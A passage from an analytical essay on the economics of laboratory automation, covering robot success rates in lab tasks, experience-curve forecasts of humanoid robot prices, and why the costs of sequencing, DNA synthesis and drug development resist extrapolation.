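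Their main concern is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Physical Intelligence's robots had folded laundry and tidied rooms in homes they had not seen before, but most demonstrations showed one task in one setting. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the best of four models succeeded 72.3% of the time in familiar conditions and 58.5% with new objects in new positions.

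None of the 14 tasks takes place in a scientific laboratory. A laboratory has some of the advantages of a warehouse, because plates and tubes come in standard sizes and staff can keep everything in a fixed place. But laboratory procedures also require precision and long sequences of steps, both of which were difficult for robots elsewhere.

### Two tests on laboratory work

In *BioAgent*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a two-armed robot two routine jobs with a six-well plate, a dish for growing cells. The shorter job was to add a liquid to the plate and put the plate in an incubator, which took 20 steps. The longer job was to fetch the plate, remove the old liquid and wash the wells, which took 31 steps.

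Software compared each protocol with the skills the robot already had, and people demonstrated missing ones where necessary. Some skills used a foundation model, and others replayed a recorded movement, adjusted to the object's position. Preparing the first job took 360 minutes of recorded human time, which comes to $600 at $100 an hour. The second took 114 minutes, because the robot already had 17 of the 24 skills it needed and reused them unchanged.

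The robot completed the shorter job in 54% of 50 runs and the longer one in 40%, with no attempt to recover from errors. A run counted as successful if the robot achieved every required outcome in order and kept to the protocol's limits. Its individual skills succeeded 96.9% of the time on average, and 17 of the 25 worked in all 50 trials. Zhang and colleagues also adapted three rival systems to the same robot. These averaged 41% to 54% on the same skills, and none finished the shorter job. The study reports no results on the health of living cells.

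In *WetRobo*, Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) wanted biologists to be able to use a robot without recording demonstrations or training a model. They gave OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent that writes software, control of a robot arm and cameras, and instructions such as "Lift the bottle cap." The agent wrote programs, tried them on the arm and revised them. It removed the cap in two laboratories with different grippers, cameras and lighting, after 62 minutes in one and 49 in the other. A foundation model trained on recordings from one laboratory worked there but failed in the other.

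The agent also lifted the lid of a Petri dish, but it opened an incubator door in only one of the two laboratories. In the other laboratory, it could not line up the arm reliably and stopped before touching the door. Each result comes from a single period of trial and error, so the chance of success in a third laboratory is unknown. Once the agent had a working program for the door, it repeated the task in under three and a half minutes.

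Removing the cap used 41 million tokens in one laboratory and 23 million in the other. This approach uses reasoning in place of some of the engineer's time needed to set up a procedure, and reasoning has been getting cheaper much faster than an engineer's time.

### The arithmetic of long procedures

Small error rates add up over a long procedure. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*ⁿ. For 50 steps, that chance is about 61% if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and about 95% if each succeeds 99.9% of the time.

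The BioAgent results fit this formula closely. If each step succeeds 96.9% of the time, the formula predicts a success rate of 53% for 20 steps and 38% for 31, and the robot achieved 54% and 40%. Part of the match is luck, because the two jobs use different mixtures of skills.

If the robot also notices and repairs a share *r* of its failures, the chance that a step succeeds rises to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). At 99% per step, repairing half of the failures raises the chance of finishing 50 steps from 61% to 78%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 95%, the same as cutting the failure rate of each step from 1% to 0.1%.

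The BioAgent robot could repeat a failed step or fix the cause first, for example by repositioning a crooked tube before tightening its cap. This raised its success rate to 66% in the shorter job and 58% in the longer one. By the formula, it repaired about a third of its failures in the shorter job and two-fifths in the longer one.

Some errors can't be fixed this way. If a pipette has released only half its liquid, repeating the movement would add too much, so the software has to end the run. The robot may also miss an error. In a separate set of 40 attempts at the longer job, 24 completed all 31 steps, but three of those failed the final checks.

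When the robot cannot repair an error, a person has to. Suppose a procedure has 50 steps and takes an hour, a technician costs $40 an hour, and each failure takes ten minutes to fix, after which the run continues.

| Success per step | Runs without a failure | Technician's time per run | Cost of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.9% | 21% | 15.5 minutes | $10.33 |
| 99% | 61% | 5 minutes | $3.33 |
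| 99.9% | 95% | 30 seconds | $0.33 |

At 99%, one technician could in theory look after 12 robots, but only if the robots can detect when they need help. If a technician has to watch a single robot for mistakes, that labour costs $40 an hour however rarely the robot fails, and the technician could be doing some of the work instead. Overnight runs save the most labour, but a robot that gets stuck at midnight may have to wait until morning for help, and the cells may die before then.

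### Control, touch and missing data

Binder argues that the obstacle to making robots reliable enough is control, not hardware. People have used remotely operated machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and also to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a machine can do skilled work with a person at the controls, its motors and grippers must be good enough. Binder adds that amputees have farmed and welded using hooks with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He expects that an AI able to do every remote job could take over the controls, because some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, already demand spatial reasoning and physical prediction.

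Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, is a prominent sceptic. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human skill relies heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numb fingertips struggle to light a match. Video doesn't record touch, so Brooks doubts that any amount of it can teach robots dexterity. He adds that engineers have long had good ways to record sound and images but have no comparable tradition for touch.

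Some later evidence goes against him. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the creator of a set of challenge tasks says he had expected that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. After enough demonstrations, Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. But these are the robots that averaged about 52%, so touch may still matter for doing such tasks reliably.

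Binder's step from remote work to manual work is also uncertain. Anthropic found that general AI models perform far worse when they control a robot arm directly than when they work through a model trained on robot movements. Even the best general models, when supervising the trained model, did somewhat worse overall than the trained model alone, although they helped with tasks it could not do by itself. Binder is writing about future systems that could do all remote work, so these results do not refute the argument. But today's models have become very good at much remote work without becoming comparably good at manual work.

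Good advice does not necessarily give people manual skill either. In a randomised trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), those with AI help did not complete laboratory work significantly more often than those without it. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what later models could do.

How well each position holds up depends on the laboratory task. Opening tubes supports Binder's position, because the BioAgent robot did not need nimble fingers to do it. The robot placed each tube in a capping machine, which removed the cap in all 50 trials. Tightening the cap again worked only 84% of the time. In the WetRobo trials, one gripper's motor measured how hard it was pressing, which helped the agent tell a firm grasp from a miss. The other gripper had no such signal, and the agent succeeded by checking the camera images and how far the jaws had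 closed.

Existing hardware can handle living cells when people program it carefully. Oikawa and colleagues cite Maholo, a two-armed robot that other researchers combined with optimisation software to improve a procedure for turning cells into a specialised type. Learning to handle cells is harder because the feedback comes late. A dropped tube is obvious at once, but the effects of rough pipetting or slight contamination may not show until days later. Recordings that connect a robot's movements with the health of the cells will therefore be slow to collect, which supports Brooks's point about missing data even if touch is not the problem.

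Brooks's case is strongest for repairing an instrument. The nearest task in Epoch AI's assessment is connecting the cables inside a PC, and no robot had attempted the whole task. One robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each, and the battery maker CATL claims a 99% success rate with flexible cables. The sockets were easy to reach in both cases, but a technician repairing a plate reader may have to feel for a connector behind a panel or loosen a stuck screw without breaking it.

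An AI model could do much of the work of diagnosing faults, and manufacturers could build instruments from modules that a robot can swap. Such instruments would fit Binder's point that machines need not keep using workstations designed for people. But laboratories will still have to pay someone to open and repair the instruments they own now, even if robots do all the pipetting.

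## Extrapolating the price of robots

A robot that could do all the handwork in a laboratory would save money only if it cost less than the people it replaced. Most forecasts that it will do so rest on the experience curve, or Wright's law. Theodore Wright described it for aeroplanes in 1936: the cost of making one unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles. That percentage is the learning rate. After *n* doublings:

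cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

With a learning rate of 20%, a machine that costs $100 today will cost $80 after one doubling of cumulative production, $64 after two and about $11 after ten. Each doubling takes twice as many units as the last. For a company that has made 1,000 machines, the first doubling takes another 1,000 and the tenth takes another 512,000.

A simpler method is to extend a time trend, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year however many units the industry makes. The two methods often fit the past equally well. In the data used in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), solar modules became about 23% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, which took roughly 2.2 years, so their cost fell steadily by about 11% a year. The forecasts diverge when the growth of production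 changes. If cumulative production grew by only 5% a year, the experience curve would predict a fall of less than 2% a year, while the time trend would still predict 11%.

This matters for robots because people who expect cheap robots usually expect production to surge, and a surge lowers costs only if production causes the savings. Companies do learn by making things, and large factories buy parts more cheaply, but a lower price also raises production by attracting customers. The calculation can therefore be very misleading. The cost of milk, for example, fell by about 2% a year over several decades while cumulative production grew by less than 1% a year, which implies a learning rate of 83%. Dairy farmers can hardly have learned that much from producing slightly more milk, so something else must have lowered the cost.

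### Ten doublings from $100,000

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, applied the experience curve to humanoid robots in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025). He assumes that a humanoid costs about $100,000 and that the industry makes perhaps 10,000 a year. A thousandfold increase in production is ten doublings. He takes his 20% learning rate from solar energy and mentions estimates of 5% to 40% in other industries.

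| Learning rate | Price after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | about $60,000 |
| 20% | about $10,700 |
| 40% | about $600 |

The ends of the range differ by a factor of 100 because the formula compounds the difference ten times. Both ends have precedents, since Lafond and colleagues' estimated exponents imply learning rates of about 5% for wind turbines and 44% for transistors.

The low figure of $600 is hard to believe for a machine with dozens of motors. Todd estimates that a car costs around $10,000 to manufacture and weighs 1,500 kilograms, which works out to roughly $7 a kilogram. An 80-kilogram robot at $600 would cost less than $8 a kilogram, so its motors, gears and sensors would have to be nearly as cheap by weight as a car. Todd thinks $1,000 is plausible in the long run because a robot needs so little material, but doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement remain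 difficult to make.

Todd applies the formula to annual output, whereas Wright's law concerns cumulative production. The two give the same answer if output grows at a steady rate. For example, if output has doubled every year, the industry has made about 20,000 humanoids in total. After ten more years of doubling, it will be making about 10 million a year and will have made about 20 million in total, so both figures will have grown a thousandfold.

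The two rules give different prices if growth is uneven. If output jumped to 10 million a year and stayed there, the price would stay at $10,700 under a rule based on annual output. Under Wright's law, it would keep falling, but more and more slowly, reaching about $5,500 after 16 years. How long the doublings take depends on how fast factories can expand, which neither rule predicts.

### What has made humanoids cheaper

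The starting price of $100,000 was already too high for some humanoid robots. Unitree, a Chinese company that says it sold more humanoids than any other in 2025, published its sales figures when it applied to list its shares in Shanghai. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* gives the average price of its humanoids in 2023 as 593,400 yuan, or about $85,000. CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026) gives an average of 167,600 yuan, or roughly $25,000, for the first nine months of 2025. The average price fell 72% in two years.

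Starting prices are even lower. In spring 2026, the medium-sized G1 started at 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) and the small R1 Air at 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. The average price in 2025 was about twice the G1's starting price, so many customers must have bought larger or better-equipped robots. The basic G1 doesn't include the dexterous hands it would need for most laboratory work.

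An average price can fall because the company makes the same robot more cheaply, because it accepts a smaller profit on each one, or because customers switch to a smaller model. We can separate the first two using Unitree's accounts. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports sales of 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025. Subtracting Gasgoo's numbers for the first two years leaves 5,217 for 2025. *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026) reports that Unitree's revenue from humanoids that year was 868 million yuan. The gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the robot, is from *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026).

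| Unitree's humanoids | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sold | 5 | 410 | 5,217 |
| Average price, yuan | 593,400 | 260,700 | about 166,400 |
| Gross margin | 87.67% | 69.26% | 63.18% |
| Implied production cost, yuan | about 73,200 | about 80,100 | about 61,300 |

The average price fell by 427,000 yuan between 2023 and 2025, but the average production cost fell by only about 12,000, so nearly all of the fall in price came from lower profit on each robot. The 2023 price is a poor starting point for any trend because Unitree sold five robots that year, to customers who had few alternatives. Between 2024 and 2025, lower production costs account for about a fifth of the fall in price.

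Even that fifth partly reflects a shift to smaller robots rather than cheaper manufacturing. Unitree launched the G1 in May 2024, and 郑 reports that it costs less to make than the full-sized H1 that Unitree had mainly sold before. The company's finance director also credits savings in production and purchasing. Unitree doesn't publish costs for each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the saving came from making smaller robots.

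The price series nevertheless looks like a textbook experience curve. Unitree's cumulative sales doubled about 6.4 times in 2024 and 3.8 times in 2025, and the average price fell 12% and 11% per doubling. But the production cost rose about 1% per doubling in 2024 and fell 7% per doubling in 2025, so the prices alone might suggest a steady learning rate that the costs don't show. Lafond and colleagues warn of this problem in their own data, much of which consists of prices because companies rarely publish their costs.

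Unitree's four-legged robots are better evidence that production costs can fall quickly. Between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, their average price fell from 38,600 yuan to about 27,200, and their average production cost fell faster, from about 22,300 yuan to 12,100. Cumulative sales doubled at most 3.9 times in this period, so the cost fell by at least 14% per doubling. That is not far from Todd's 20%, although the mix of models changed here too. The humanoids share some parts with these robots, so Unitree had relevant experience before it sold its first five humanoids. Counting doublings from five therefore understates the learning rate for humanoids.

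None of these figures is the price of a fixed level of capability, because nobody publishes the price of a robot that can, say, complete a given laboratory procedure 99% of the time. Gasgoo reports that universities and research institutions are still the main buyers of Unitree's humanoids. Todd's estimate is for robots that can truly substitute for human workers, and no company yet sells one for laboratory work.

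### Industrial arms and the cost of installing them

Industrial robot arms have a much longer price record. *Robots at Work* (2018), by the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, reports that their average price in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or 4.5% a year. After adjustment for improvements in quality, it fell by about four-fifths, or about 10% a year. The fall in average price therefore understates the progress in arms. For humanoids, it may overstate progress, because buyers have moved to smaller models.

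Before a factory can use a robot arm, someone has to bolt it down, fit a gripper, connect it to the other machines, make it safe and program it. The Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2015 that buying, installing and programming a spot-welding robot in the US car industry cost $182,000 in 2005 and $133,000 in 2014. By that estimate, the cost fell only 3.4% a year, even though car factories install many such robots and have decades of experience.

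A common rule of thumb is that an installed system costs about three times as much as its arm. A system built around a $30,000 arm for moving plates would then cost about $90,000. If ten doublings at a 20% learning rate cut the price of the arm to about $3,200 and nothing else changed, the system would still cost about $63,000, or 30% less. The other $60,000 is mostly for engineers' time and site-specific equipment, which do not become cheaper merely because a factory makes more arms.

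General-purpose robots are attractive partly because they might avoid much of this cost. Preparing the BioAgent robot's first job cost only $600 in recorded human time. That figure excludes the work of building the system, and the robot often failed. If reliability improves, laboratories could save more from cheaper set-up than from cheaper hardware.

### How well cost forecasts have done

Researchers have tested methods like Todd's by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the cost data up to some past year and comparing it with what happened next. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules this way on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the time trend close behind. A rule based on annual output, which is in effect what Todd used,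 did worse over short periods but not dramatically worse overall. A rule that combined time and cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the paper left it out of the final comparison.

Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much across technologies as across rules. Choosing the right rule therefore matters much less than knowing whether robot prices will behave like those of transistors or wind turbines.

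Nagy and colleagues also forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels, using data up to 2009. For 2020 they expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grew from a factor of 2 in either direction for 2020 to a factor of about 5 for 2030. These ranges show the typical size of an error, so the true cost could easily fall outside them.

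Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how such errors grow. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a trend: each year it moves by the average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and *τ* the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

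*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

*K* measures how much the yearly changes vary. The *τ* in the last bracket accounts for future shocks, which more data cannot reduce. The *τ*²/*m* accounts for error in estimating the trend, which matters more for longer forecasts and less when there is more data. The table applies the formula with *K* = 0.15, the value for solar modules. An entry of 2 means the true cost would typically be about twice or half the forecast.

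| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 2.4 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to carry over into the next. In hindcasts more than 11 years ahead, there were also signs that progress had been slower than the trend implied. Farmer and Lafond corrected for the carry-over between years in their forecast for solar modules. They gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013, even after 33 years of steep decline.

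These results are encouraging for technologies that have a long record of getting cheaper. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in 1960 would not have known to exclude nuclear power. Robots are unlikely to follow the same path, since robot arms and four-legged robots have already become much cheaper. But there is no comparable record of how reliably robots do laboratory work, so a forecast of the price of a robot that can do that work is less well supported than a forecast of the price of its hardware.

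### Why three years of prices predict so little

Unitree's average humanoid price fell by 56% from 2023 to 2024 and by 36% from 2024 to 2025. Farmer and Lafond's formula works only with more than three yearly changes, so it can't be used here. Their method can still give a range, but with only two changes the range is very wide. Continuing the average trend gives a price of about 88,000 yuan for 2026, with a 95% range from about 1,400 yuan to 5.4 million yuan.

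The range is so wide that it includes an implausible price of 1,400 yuan for a humanoid this year, because two price changes give almost no information about how much prices vary from year to year. A forecaster could reasonably narrow it using the cost of the parts, current list prices and the history of other machines. The forecast would then depend mostly on judgement about which machines are comparable, and much less on the humanoid prices themselves. Todd's range of learning rates is one such judgement.

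The good performance of Wright's law in tests also depends on knowing future production, which a forecaster of robot prices would have to predict. Lafond and colleagues tested the law on 51 technologies using the true production figures for the forecast years, and still found it only slightly more accurate than a time trend. If a forecaster expects production to double ten times and it doubles only seven times, a 20% learning rate gives a price of about $21,000, nearly twice the expected $10,700.

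Past tests also provide little evidence about how well the two methods would forecast prices during a boom. The methods performed similarly because production of most technologies in the data grew at a fairly steady rate. In the error formula that Lafond and colleagues derived for the experience curve, uncertainty about the learning rate adds more to the forecast error when production grows faster in the future than it did in the data. A forecast would have this problem if it applied a learning rate estimated from decades of data on industrial arms to a thousandfold expansion of humanoids.

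### From the price of a robot to the cost of an hour

A laboratory buys a robot for the useful hours it works, so the relevant price is the cost per hour over the robot's working life. Todd assumes three years of continuous work, or 26,280 hours, so a $10,000 robot costs 38 cents an hour. If it works only 2,000 hours a year over the same three years, as it might in a laboratory that runs on weekdays, it costs $1.67 an hour.

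Todd allows a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which doubles the hardware cost over a three-year life. Electricity adds about 3 cents an hour. Computing is the largest cost at first. He estimates that a robot might need 180,000 tokens an hour, which would have cost about $10 with OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. He expects this cost to fall threefold a year, to just over 1 cent an hour after six years.

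That rate looks conservative next to recent estimates that the cost of AI tasks falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. But his token count may be too low, because the agent in the WetRobo trials used at least 23 million tokens in about an hour, although most of those went to set-up.

Todd concludes that a humanoid will eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run, and plausibly less than 20 cents, excluding supervision. A 99% success rate per step would in theory let one technician look after 12 robots. If the technician earns $40 an hour, supervision adds $3.33 to the cost of each robot-hour. The next table combines this with Todd's other assumptions, for robots that work 2,000 hours a year after six more years of falling computing prices.

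| Cost per robot-hour | 5% learning rate | 20% learning rate | 40% learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and maintenance | $19.96 | $3.58 | $0.20 |
| Electricity and computing | $0.04 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Supervision | $3.33 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Total | about $23.30 | about $7.00 | about $3.60 |

The hundredfold uncertainty about the robot's price leads to only a 6.5-fold uncertainty about the hourly cost. The robot is about 18 times cheaper at the highest learning rate than at the middle one, but the hourly cost only halves, because supervision then makes up more than 90% of it. Once a robot's price is below about $10,000, a laboratory would gain more from one that needs less supervision than from a cheaper one.

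An hour of a robot's work is also worth less than an hour of a person's if the robot is slower. A robot that costs $7 an hour and takes 3 to 10 times as long as a person, as in Epoch AI's assessment, would do an hour of a technician's work for $21 to $70, compared with $40 for the technician. Halving the price of the robot would lower its hourly cost from $7 to about $5.20, while doubling its speed at the same hourly cost would halve the cost of the work.

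## Why the cost of an experiment is harder to extrapolate

Even a perfect forecast of robot prices would cover only the cost of the manual work in an experiment. Materials, instruments and design also cost money, and scientists keep changing what they want to measure. The cost of experiments is therefore likely to be harder to forecast than the price of reasoning, though these difficulties matter much less for sequencing a genome than for trying a new procedure.

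### An experiment has no constant unit

Benchmarks provide a fixed unit for pricing reasoning, but experiments in general have no such unit because the questions they address change. In 2010, a drug screen might have counted the surviving cells in each well. Today, a laboratory may also measure how thousands of genes responded. The newer screen can be better value even if it costs more.

The average cost of an experiment can rise while every type of experiment gets cheaper. For example, a laboratory might run 90 simple tests at $100 each and ten complex ones at $2,000 each, for an average of $290. If prices then fall to $50 and $1,500, more of the complex tests might seem worth running. If the laboratory now runs 50 of each, its average rises to $775.

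The closest thing to a fixed unit in biology is the human genome. NHGRI, the US National Human Genome Research Institute, has published what sequencing costs at the centres it funds, starting in 2001. In simplified form, its calculation is

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

In the formula, a human genome has 3 billion bases, or letters of DNA. Coverage is the average number of times the machines read each base. NHGRI assumed 6-fold coverage for the older machines, which read long pieces of DNA, and 30-fold for the most common newer ones, which read short pieces. These newer machines must read five times as many bases per genome, so a forecaster who used the cost per base would have overstated the saving on a genome by a factor of five.

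Even the cost of a genome does not refer to quite the same product from year to year. The Human Genome Project finished its reference sequence in 2003 with fewer than one error in 100,000 bases, while most genomes since then have been less accurate drafts. NHGRI estimates that in 2006 a draft cost about $14 million and a finished sequence would have cost $20 million to $25 million. Its figures include labour, reagents, machines and overheads, but not assembling or interpreting the sequence.

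### Costs within biology have moved in opposite directions

Different kinds of biological work have very different cost histories. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* compiles NHGRI's figures for sequencing. Carlson (2022), who has tracked DNA prices since 2000, collected the figures for synthesis (making DNA with a chosen sequence). Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* provides the figure for new drugs.

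| | Period | Change | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing a human genome | 2001–2022 | $95 million to about $500 | −44% |
| Making a gene, per base | 2003–2017 | $4 to 2 cents | −32% |
| Making a short DNA strand, per base | 2003–2017 | 15 cents to 5 cents | −8% |
| Research spending per new drug, after inflation | 1950–2010 | roughly a hundredfold rise | +8% |

The average for sequencing doesn't show a sudden drop in cost in 2008. That January, the centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. A genome cost about $3 million that month and about $750,000 later in the year.

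The cost of sequencing a genome is the best-measured cost in biology, but past trends would have predicted it poorly. Extending the average decline from 2001 to 2006 would have predicted a cost of about $450,000 in 2015, but by the end of that year it was less than $1,500. Extending the much faster decline from 2006 to 2015 would have predicted about $2 in 2022, when the actual cost was about $500. Both forecasts would have been wrong by a factor of more than 200, the first too high and the second too low.

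Recent figures for sequencing costs are also less independent. NHGRI's series, shown in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, ends in 2022. Later figures tend to come from manufacturers, such as Illumina's price of about $200 for 2024, which *BAR-CAT* cites.

DNA synthesis prices are harder to follow. Manufacturers make short DNA strands, called oligos, and join them into genes. Silicon chips can make thousands or even millions of oligos at once, but *On-Chip DNA Assembly via Dielectrophoresis* explains that gene prices remain high because manufacturers still join and purify the strands off the chip. Carlson's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) can estimate the price of chip-made oligos only to within a hundredfold range, from a thousandth to a tenth of a cent per base.

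Recent estimates for whole genes are higher than the 2 cents per base that Carlson recorded in 2017, but they cover different products, so the figures do not form a trend. *DNA storage* cites a market report that gives about 9 cents, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* gives 10 to 30 euro cents. In March 2025 the manufacturer Elegen cut its lowest price to 15 cents, for long and complex pieces that it checks by sequencing. Carlson adds that companies have often sold DNA for less than it cost to make, and that many went bankrupt. A low price may therefore mean that a company is losing money, and prices can rise again when it closes.

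Animal studies need care and space, and nothing makes these cheaper the way faster chips make computing cheaper. If the charge is $1 a day per cage, keeping 100 mice in 20 cages for 2.5 years costs about $18,000. If the charge rose by 3% a year, the same study would cost about $24,500 a decade later. That rate is plausible because the US National Institutes of Health's price index for biomedical research, which covers salaries, supplies and animals, has risen by 2% to 4% in most years since 2000.

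Clinical trials have helped push up the cost of new drugs. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated in 2016 that each approved drug took about $1.4 billion in direct spending, including failures, and that trials in people accounted for roughly 70% of it. Adding the cost of tying up money for years brought the total to $2.6 billion. That total had grown 8.5% a year after inflation since their previous study.

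### Eroom's law

From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. Approvals held fairly steady at 20 to 30 a year while spending grew. In 2012 Scannell and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

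Cheaper screening and sequencing over that period did not produce cheaper drugs. *Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov* (2021), a summary of the original paper, lists three of the biggest causes that paper proposed: new drugs have to improve on old ones, regulators demand more evidence, and companies came to rely on screening compounds against single molecules although they understood the diseases poorly.

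In his later essay, Scannell gives the most weight to competition from old drugs. When a patent expires, the drug's price often falls to about a tenth, but it still works just as well. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. A company gains little from a slightly better antidepressant, so it turns to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where researchers have had less success.

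Those diseases also tend to have the least reliable laboratory tests. A test that accurately predicts what happens in patients leads to good drugs, which eventually become generics, and companies then have little reason to keep using the test. Poor tests stay in use because they never lead to a drug good enough to end the search. Scannell adds that companies have little incentive to pay for better tests, because competitors can copy the discovery once early trials in patients succeed.

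Under this explanation, the price of a screening run can fall for decades while the cost of a new drug rises. The explanation is hard to check because nobody has a long record of how well each test predicted results in patients. The other causes could also account for part of the rise.

The trend broke around 2010, two years before the law was named. Approvals have roughly doubled since then. Scannell attributes part of the improvement to drugs for rare diseases with simple genetic causes, where researchers can build better tests. The average new drug also has fewer eligible patients, so the number of approvals overstates the recovery.

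More recent figures are mixed. Deloitte, a consultancy, estimates that research and development cost $2.67 billion per drug candidate in 2025, with a return of 7.0%, but only 2.9% without GLP-1 drugs, which treat obesity and diabetes. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that research spending rose 45% over five years while the number of new projects fell 32%, so spending per new project more than doubled. Companies may simply be choosing their projects more carefully.

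Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026) reports that the recorded number of drugs in development fell 3.9% in the year to January 2026, partly because the company that counts them changed its data system.

*Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* extends Eroom's law to 2329, when one new drug would cost more than the whole world produces. The essay calls this extrapolation ludicrous. But the same method gives a 63-cent drug screen when applied to a fast decline, and Eroom's law was based on 60 years of data.

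### Custom equipment tends to get cheaper more slowly

Experience curves work best for mass-produced products. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates for energy technologies and attributed the differences to how complex the design is and how much engineers have to adapt the technology to each site.

In Roberts's interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggests judging a technology's complexity by asking whether engineers who change one component have to change others, and whether they know how. A phone takes a larger battery of the same voltage without further changes, but a wind turbine with longer blades may collapse. Malhotra and Schmidt distinguish three levels of complexity (simple, design-intensive and complex) and three of customisation (standardised, mass-customised and customised). Mass-customised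 products, such as rooftop solar panels, have a standard core that people adapt to the site.

Simple, standardised products such as solar modules tend to get cheaper fastest. The most complex or most customised products, such as nuclear power stations, tend to get cheaper most slowly. IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020) explains that engineers can't easily simulate a very complex technology or test it in a laboratory, so they have to learn from the few examples in use. Much of what they learn about a customised technology at one site does not apply at the next.

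Malhotra and Schmidt studied only energy technologies, so placing laboratory equipment in their scheme takes some judgement.

| Equipment | Complexity | Customisation | Expected fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting robot | Design-intensive | Mass-customised | Moderate |
| Custom workcell | Design-intensive or complex | Customised | Slow |
| Animal facility | Complex | Customised | Slow |

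A factory can make thousands of identical pipetting robots, but each laboratory has to adjust its own to the liquids and plates it uses. In a workcell, switching to a different model of plate reader may require a new grip for the arm, new software and a new schedule. In an animal facility, new cages can affect the ventilation, the washing machines and the staff's routines. The building also has to satisfy local rules.

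*Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory* (Holland and Davies, 2020) estimates that a machine for one task, such as a centrifuge, costs roughly £500 to £60,000, while a fully automatic system costs roughly £100,000 to £1 million. The tenfold range for fully automatic systems shows that two of them may have little in common.

DNA technology fits the scheme less well. A column-made oligo is a simple, standard product, but its price fell only 8% a year. A possible reason comes from Schmidt, who says that a product also needs a fairly complicated manufacturing process to get much cheaper, because each step is a chance to save money. A stone axe, for example, takes so few steps that even a robot could not make one much more cheaply.

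Sequencing machines are complicated, yet sequencing became cheaper faster than anything else in the comparison. Each machine repeats one small reaction on an enormous number of DNA fragments, and many laboratories buy the same model. This fits the argument in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* (Wilson, 2023) that people learn faster from small, cheap units they can repeat many times. An experiment might therefore get cheaper quickly if engineers can shrink and repeat its central step, even when the machine around it is complex.

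Companies can also change where a technology falls in the scheme. Early wind turbines varied a great deal, but manufacturers later settled on common platforms and adapted details such as the blade coating to each climate. Ginkgo's carts apply the same idea to workcells. If the carts succeed, workcell prices could fall faster than they have so far, and extrapolating from past prices would then overestimate future ones.

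### A laboratory can switch to automation all at once

The cost of automating a procedure can fall for years before it has any visible effect. In the earlier break-even example, a run cost $50 by hand, or $10 on a machine after $4,000 of set-up. A laboratory that changes the procedure every 50 runs keeps working by hand, because the machine would cost $90 per run. If the set-up cost fell by 15% a year and the other costs stayed the same, the machine would still cost about $52 per run after four years, and the laboratory would have no financial reason to switch until the fifth.

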